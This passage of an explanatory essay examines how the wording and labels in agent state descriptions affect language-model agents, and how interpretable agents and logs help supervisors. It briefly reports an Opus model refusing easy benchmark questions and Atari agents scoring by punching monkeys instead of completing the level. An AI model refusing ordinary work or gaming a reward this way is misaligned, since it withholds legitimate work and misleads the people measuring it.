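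Accuracy depends heavily on the replacement words. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, wrote 300 puzzles in 15 vocabularies. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 96% with the normal words and between 5% and 47% with the others. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent but misleading story, such as planting and harvesting. With one set of random strings, the model identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed far less reasoning.

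Training mattered more than size in this study. The scores of three models with 32 billion parameters fell from 38%, 81% and 96% on the plain puzzles to 0%, 8% and 35% on one renamed version. The score of a model with 70 billion parameters fell from 66% to 10%.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and then replaced every name with a random string.

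| Model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random strings | Change | Blocksworld tasks only (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% | 3 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% | 28 → 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% | 35 → 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% | 34 → 31 |

This is the best evidence that sensitivity to words fades, though the improvement is uneven. Gemini 3 Pro solved 45% more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro with normal names, but lost about the same share when the names changed.

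Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized the disguised puzzle in four of the eight domains, so it may have relied partly on memory. But it lost seven tasks out of 104 in those domains and seven out of 141 in the four it never recognized, so recognition can't explain why it lost so few. It had to reason much longer about the renamed tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. An agent that has to choose an action twice a second, as in the shooting game, can't reason for that long.

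Corrêa and colleagues didn't test misleading words, which gave QwQ the most trouble and resemble a badly chosen label more than random strings do. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a generation behind Gemini 4.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven small or older models the same questions with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. One common method scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. By this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives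 a range of 17 points for the second method, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers, as they did when GPT-4o answered relabeled questions. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under all 12 sets of instructions or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the instructions, and that share was 48% for the hardest science questions. Hua and colleagues see these results as evidence of stability, but the results are less reassuring for an agent, which acts on each answer separately.

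A harness can also be as rigid as a bad scoring method. If the expected command is "RETREAT" and the model outputs "fall back", the action may fail even though it was a good choice.

### How much help models need to play Pokémon

Playing Pokémon is another test of whether stronger models depend less on how a harness describes the world. When Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red in 2025, the model needed an overlay to make sense of the graphics, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. *Research Notes*, which recounts running three models from that period on the same game, describes performance as highly dependent on the harness.

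Later models needed less help from the harness to finish Pokémon. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Gemini finished the game with progressively weaker harnesses, the latest of which had no minimap, no list of walkable squares and no ready-made tools for finding routes or solving boulder puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. The earlier Opus 4.5 had spent weeks in one building because it overlooked a key card on the floor, even though the harness marked such objects with a small text label. It also couldn't see the floor switches in a later puzzle, but Opus 4.7 could.

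Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* then reported that Fable 5 completed Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness that provided only images. But qingze notes in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* that Anthropic published no harness code, step count or number of attempts.

The harness usually changed along with the model, so these runs don't isolate the model's contribution. Opus 4.7 had access to a zoom tool and saved screenshots and could press more buttons per turn, but recent versions of the harness also dropped some of the hints that earlier models received. Nobody appears to have run the older models in the new harness.

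*Orak* (2025) compares models more fairly by giving 12 of them the same text description of Pokémon Red. Six open models with up to 8 billion parameters scored zero, as did GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. GPT-4o scored 38.9, Claude 3.7 scored 63.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3. Adding screen images raised GPT-4o's score only to 41.7 and left Gemini's unchanged. The same description was therefore much more useful to some models than to others, but these results are little evidence of how the models would respond to other descriptions.

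A model that already remembers the game also needs less from the harness. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze reports that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. An agent running a company's own warehouse would lack this advantage, because there is no published walkthrough of the warehouse. Knowledge of related games can mislead a model. Opus 4.7 walked past a Pokémon Center whose sign read "Poké" and mistook it for a shop, because shops have blue roofs in later games.

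### Right once but not every time

There is evidence that problems persist in the newest models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right on four tries at each of a family's four variants.

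If *c*ⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on variant *j*, the score for a family is

∏ⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *n*. This is a harsh measure. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries has *c* = 5 on one variant and 6 on the others, so it scores 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

The five best models made mistakes concentrated on particular questions, so they averaged higher than the roughly 60% they would have scored if their mistakes had been random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and had a 97.5% chance of being right on four tries in a row at the same question, so nearly all its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to consistent failures and half to answers that varied between tries.

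When a top model had trouble with a family, it was usually with only one of the four variants. Sensitivity to presentation could explain this, but some variants were probably just harder, since they don't always contain the same facts or have the same answer. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. The exam therefore shows that current models can still fail after a small change to an easy question, but not that wording alone causes the failures.

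Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. More reasoning did little to prevent the visual mistakes. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score on math and step-by-step procedures from 55% to 98%, but its score on visual questions only from 67% to 70%. More reasoning may therefore help an agent much more with a text description than with a screenshot.

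Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so everyday questions should cause fewer errors. People answered the original question in each family correctly on 90.8% of single tries. Nobody tested them on repeats and variants, so we don't know whether they would be more consistent than the best models.

### Comparing models within a study

In *Humanity's First Exam*, larger models were usually more reliable. GPT-6 Luna scored 26% on the strict measure and GPT-6 Astra scored 83%. But Gemini 4 Neon scored 86% against 81% for the larger Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% against 63% for Opus 5.5. The last two gaps are within the margin of error, and Opus scored lower partly because it sometimes refused to answer.

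The refund study is the best comparison of how models of different sizes respond to a label. The recorded decisions made Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna more likely to match them, but had no such effect on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. This supports the view that the sensitivity fades as models get stronger, although the requests may have been easier for the larger models.

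*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on web research and customer service. Renaming or reordering the fields in the agents' tools barely affected most models' success rates, but rewording the user's instructions still affected the success rates of many models. Larger models generally coped better with such changes, though they were often less consistent from run to run. The test compares average accuracy before and after each change, so it would miss differences in individual answers that cancel out.

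Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee resistance to false information. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) found that more accurate agents sometimes lost more when researchers introduced errors into a scientific task. But these errors change the stated facts, so the result concerns the fidelity of a description more than its wording.

Other studies can't be used to compare stronger and weaker models. The 82-model framing test used only one pair of wordings, and the two wordings left out different outcomes. The relabeling study used different settings for different groups of models. The eight models that Wong and colleagues compared differed in training as well as size.

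### What a better reader can't fix

Some losses come from the description and would remain even if the model read it perfectly. Let *V*(state) be the reward an ideal agent would earn with the full state, *V*(description) what it would earn with only the description, and *V*(model) what the actual model earns with that description. Then

*V*(state) − *V*(model) = [*V*(state) − *V*(description)] + [*V*(description) − *V*(model)]

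A stronger model can eliminate errors that come from misreading a description, but not those that come from information the description leaves out. In the health-bar example, an agent that sees only the three labels can be right at most 84% of the time. If a model is right 75% of the time, better reading could add up to nine percentage points. To gain any of the remaining 16, it would need more information, which it could get by asking for the exact figure if the harness allows it.

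The renamed puzzles belong entirely to the second bracket, because the new words preserve every rule. Most failures in *Humanity's First Exam* also belong there, since people can read the answers from the same images. The warehouse robot's problem belongs to the first bracket, because the robot sees only BLOCKED, and no future model can tell from that word whether the obstacle is a box or a person.

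A model that understands text better might react more strongly to wording in some cases, because a designer's choice of a word such as "LOW" can be evidence of danger.

### A test on current models

To find out whether the sensitivity fades in stronger models, a researcher could run several generations of one model family, such as GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same harness. The game should be new, so that no model has learned it in training, and small enough for a program to calculate the best action. The prompt would show each game state with its exact health figure, along with a sensible label, a neutral code or a misleading word. It would also explain that the labels add no information to the figure, so they should not affect the model's choice of action.

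The researcher would then measure how often a change of label alters the action, beyond the changes that occur when the same prompt repeats:

*E* = P(action changes | new label) − P(action changes | same prompt)

*E* should approach zero in newer models if the sensitivity fades, but level off above zero if the sensitivity comes from acting on any description. Another version could leave out the explanation of the labels. If the newest models reacted to the words only in that version, they would be inferring something from them rather than failing to read the figure. A version with labels but no figures would test whether missing information limits even the newest models, as it should.

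The effects may be small in strong models, so the test would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of changed actions from 2% to 4% requires about 1,140 moments in each condition. Repeating the test at a low reasoning setting would also be useful, because a model that ignores a misleading label after thousands of tokens of reasoning may still follow it when it reasons less.

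## What labels let people see, and what they hide

People read state descriptions too. A designer may read them to find out why an agent lost a match, and a supervisor may read them to decide whether to stop it. A rule such as "retreat when health is LOW" is more useful to these readers than a large neural network, because they can read it, judge whether it is sensible and change it.

The hand-written system in the shooting game used rules of this kind. Hösch and colleagues had 15 people play against each type of team, and some of them worked out the retreat rule by watching. One wrote that the opponents "all went to generate health at the same health percentage". A rule that is easy to read can also make an agent predictable. One of the 15 players chose the rule-based team as the most human-like, and nine chose the team directed by Gemma.

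Gemma is harder to check. Its labels let a person see what information it had at each moment, but the rule connecting those labels to its choices is spread across 27 billion parameters, and the prompt limits its replies to two numbers with no reasoning. A supervisor can see that health was LOW and that Gemma retreated, but not whether it retreated because of the label.

### Agents that act through named concepts

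In some agents, people can also read the rule that picks the action. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games. A SCoBot starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and color. It then computes relations between them, such as the distance from the player to the ball, using formulas that a person can edit. Finally, a decision tree picks the action through a series of yes-or-no tests on these relations. The researchers made the tree by training a small neural network with reinforcement learning and converting it into a tree.

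In Skiing, for example, a SCoBot steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who knows the game can see that this makes sense.

In Pong, the tree showed that the agent mostly compared its own paddle's height with its opponent's instead of following the ball as intended, a problem nobody had noticed. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable guide because the ball flickers.

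When the opponent's paddle was then made invisible but kept playing, the SCoBot fell to the level of random play, and so did an ordinary deep network trained on the screen images. The network had evidently relied on the opponent too. Importance maps, a common inspection method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had missed this. They had marked the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have thought the network was following the ball.

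Delfosse and colleagues easily corrected the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects. An agent trained with the shorter list played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

### The cost in score

The table shows average scores from three training runs. For the last column, a person removed concepts that seemed unnecessary and, in some games, added extra rewards.

| Game | Deep network | SCoBot | SCoBot with human guidance |
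|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The SCoBots did about as well as the deep networks or better in most games. In Boxing, guidance may have lowered the score, because the person had removed the boxers' past positions, which an agent would need to work out how they are moving.

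Readable concepts make a correction easier to write, but the correction can still be wrong. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed.

The comparison may also understate how much performance an agent loses by being readable. The SCoBots got their lists of objects from the console's memory, almost without errors. The deep networks trained without reward clipping, which Mnih and colleagues had used to make all rewards the same size. With clipping and an older version of the games, the same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo.

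A high score in Kangaroo can be misleading. The player is supposed to rescue a young kangaroo at the top of the screen, but punching monkeys at the bottom earns more points. The deep networks and the unguided SCoBots didn't complete the level. The guided SCoBots did, because they received an extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo.

Named concepts also limit an agent to what its designer can name. The concepts Delfosse and colleagues used did not include the layout of a maze, which an agent would need in Ms. Pac-Man.

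### Readable rules can still be shortcuts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests how common shortcuts like the one in Pong are by changing Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. More than 120 people tried changed versions of 15 games, and their scores rose in 13. Deep networks mostly did worse, and even the most robust kind lost over half its score in 10 games.

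SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, but they still lost at least 30% in six of the 15 games. Although their concepts all had clear names, their rules depended on details of the original games. To find that dependence, someone has to read the rules closely or change the game and see whether the agent fails.

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automated the choice of concepts. Each concept is a yes-or-no label, such as whether a ball's horizontal speed is below −1. The method looks for a small set of labels that minimizes

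Σ *D*(*s*, *s*′), summed over all pairs of states with the same labels,

where *D*(*s*, *s*′) is the largest difference between the two states in the value of any action. This favors labels that separate states where the same action has very different results, as the theory of approximate abstraction recommends. When the labels were accurate, the method did better than three simpler ones in four of five tasks.

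Even well-chosen labels can be too few. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent could score only 38 out of 100 with two labels, but could score 77 with three labels that were 95% accurate. People can also correct wrong labels while the agent acts. Correcting half the labels in CartPole raised the score by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%.

However, these agents use more information than the yes-or-no label a person reads. When a neural network predicts the labels from images, Raman and colleagues give the agent the network's graded scores to avoid losing information, so two states with the same label can give the agent different inputs. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out more generally, in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, that a number trained to predict one concept may also carry other information.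 A supervisor might therefore think that "enemy near" caused a retreat when the cause was other information in the same number.

One way to check whether a model uses its concepts is to change a concept and see whether the output changes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) sets concepts to both correct and incorrect values, since a model that bypasses its concepts should respond less to either. *Prism* (2026) tested a Go-playing agent by replacing its move with a random legal one whenever a given concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the agent's win rate against the program GNU Go from 100% to 51.8%. The result shows that the agent needed good moves in those positions, but not that a person would understand the concept.

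### Readable models made from raw logs

Agents built on language models have no decision tree to read, but they leave long logs. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) adds labels to these logs afterwards. The researchers ran a security-testing agent 20 times on each of 12 practice computers with deliberate weaknesses. A language model proposed categories for the agent's actions and their results, merged those with similar meanings, and assigned every step to a category. An algorithm then built a Markov chain, a diagram of states and the probabilities of moving between them.

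The diagram shows habits that are hard to see in a single log, but it can't explain them. In one exercise, after finding the weakness it needed, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the other 70%.

These diagrams can also help other agents. A language model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one of 60 attempts without help. It succeeded in 23 when software tracked its place in the diagram and suggested one step at a time.

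Some diagrams are too large to read easily, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues simplify them. They cut one from 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success, which also removed the loops where the agent got stuck. In another case, simplification merged an important step into a group that mostly contained general exploration. The researchers have not yet tested whether the diagrams help people understand agents, but they plan to.

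### When the supervisor has the same blind spots

A supervisor who sees only the agent's labels can't catch mistakes that come from what the labels leave out. Suppose the warehouse robot that sees only BLOCKED responds by pushing whatever is in its way. The log would contain the same entry whether the obstacle was a box or a person, and a supervisor who thought BLOCKED meant a box would approve every entry.

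A second set of labels may not help if it comes from the same source as the first. In *ATLAS*, the same language model ran the agent and labeled the logs, so it could misread a result the same way twice. However, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues record common commands behind each category of action, which lets a reader check some of the labels.

Labels can also mislead a supervisor about which problem is worse. Many organizations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a label for how often something happens with a label for how severe it is. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables. One of Cox's examples, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats, uses a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks. The first spills one ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent,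 but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak gets an overall rating of MEDIUM and the second gets HIGH. In a week, the first leak spills

1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds.

The leak with the lower rating therefore loses more than five times as much fuel. A single large spill might do more damage per pound, but the ratings don't give enough information to judge that.

Ratings can even put risks in the wrong order every time two ratings differ. Cox shows this with a matrix that has two levels on each scale. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with HIGH starting at 0.5, and the true risk is their product. Two LOW labels give a LOW rating, and one LOW and one HIGH give MEDIUM. Suppose also that more frequent events are milder, so that frequency = 0.75 − severity. An event with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated MEDIUM, though its risk is only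 0.065. An event with severity 0.3 and frequency 0.45 is rated LOW, though its risk is 0.135. In this case every MEDIUM risk is at most 0.125 and every LOW risk is higher, so choosing at random would be better than dealing with the MEDIUM risks first.

The same thing can happen in the shooting game. A player with 33% health and an enemy at a distance of 0.90 has LOW health and a FAR enemy. A player with 34% health and an enemy at a distance of 0.16 has MEDIUM health and a MID enemy. A supervisor looking for LOW would worry about the first player, but the second is probably in more danger.

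People also disagree about what labels mean. The Eight to Late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood the same verbal descriptions very differently, even when given guidance on what they meant.

Labels also reflect the purposes of whoever designed them. According to The Field Guide's summary, James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how German foresters reduced a forest to a single number, its timber yield, and then planted forests to suit that number. The number was useful to a state that wanted timber, but it left out everything else in the forest. The labels in the shooting game are similarly designed for choosing tactics. They don't record whether the agents are enjoyable to play against, so Hösch and colleagues had to ask the players.

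### Label, number or both

A designer who wants to describe health has at least four options:

| The agent receives | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label only: "LOW" | Short, and easy to write rules about | Hides differences and makes a wrong label hard to detect |
| Number only: "31%" | Keeps the exact value | The reader has to know what counts as dangerous |
| Both: "LOW (31%)" | The reader can check the label | The model may follow the label and ignore the number |
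| Label, with the number on request | Short most of the time | Takes an extra step, and the agent has to know when to ask |

No published study appears to have compared all four in an agent. The closest evidence on using both a label and a number comes from *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, where the labels name possible answers instead of states. For all but one model, labels alone led to the same accuracy as labels with written definitions. The definitions may have just repeated what the labels already conveyed. But misleading labels also outweighed correct definitions, so a model may not use a number printed beside a label.

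*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (2026) suggests a fifth option, which is to give the number along with the rule for using it. The study trained classifiers on records of agents that use software tools. The classifier scored 0.283 out of 1 with a raw record of about 2,118 tokens, and 0.603 with a structured summary of about 185 tokens that included the applicable policy rule. Adding the rule to the raw record helped nearly as much, while adding the wrong rule was worse than adding none.

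In the shooting game, a designer could write "Health: 31%. Retreat below 33%." This would keep the exact value and remove the mismatch between the label LOW and the advice to retreat at "critical health", but it would help only if 33% were the right threshold.

Letting the agent ask for the exact number could keep descriptions short without making its decisions less accurate. In the earlier health-bar example, three labels allow the agent to be right 84% of the time. If it asked for the number whenever it saw MEDIUM, it would ask 33% of the time and always be right. But it would have to know that the threshold falls within MEDIUM, and in a game with two decisions a second it might not have time to ask.

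Supervisors usually have more time than the agent, so a harness can give the agent short labels and save the raw state in a log, along with the rules used to assign the labels. A supervisor can then find mistakes that the labels hide. The main drawback is the extra storage. For the warehouse robot, the log should include the camera image.

### How to test a state description

A designer can compare descriptions by replaying saved moments instead of whole games. For the shooting game, the test could work like this:

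1. Save several hundred moments from many matches, with the full raw state of each. Where possible, have an expert or a program work out the best action.
2. Send each prompt several times without changing it, and count how often the action changes. This measures chance variation, which should be low for Gemma because Hösch and colleagues used a setting that makes its replies nearly the same each time.
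3. Describe the same moments with the label only, the number only, both, and the number with a rule. Compare how often each version leads to the best action.
4. Run the boundary test described earlier, on moments just either side of a threshold, with and without labels.
5. Reword the description without changing the facts, or list the fields in a different order.
6. Look for moments that have the same description but need different actions, and add information that tells them apart.

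For the fourth step, the effect of the label is

[P(retreat | "LOW (33%)") − P(retreat | "MEDIUM (34%)")] − [P(retreat | "33%") − P(retreat | "34%")]

Suppose the agent sees the labels and retreats 70% of the time at 33% health but 30% of the time at 34%, a drop of 40 percentage points. Without the labels, it retreats 52% and 48% of the time, a drop of 4 points. The labels then account for 36 of the 40 points.

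The order of the fields is worth testing, even though it seems harmless. In *QuAD* (2026), a language model picked responses from a set, and changing only their order changed most of its picks. The overlap between its top three picks under different orders averaged 0.12, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (all the same). The repeated prompts in the second step show how much of such a change could be due to chance.

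Small tests can easily mislead. *CheeseBench* (2026) used 15 trials per condition in some of its experiments, which leaves a margin of error of about 25 percentage points when the success rate is 50%. The margin for *n* independent trials with success rate *p* is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Reducing the margin of error to five points at a 50% success rate takes about 384 trials. The threshold test compares four rates, so its margin would be up to ten points with 384 moments per rate. Two moments half a second apart are nearly the same, so they shouldn't count as independent trials.

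The designer should then play full matches with the best versions, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.
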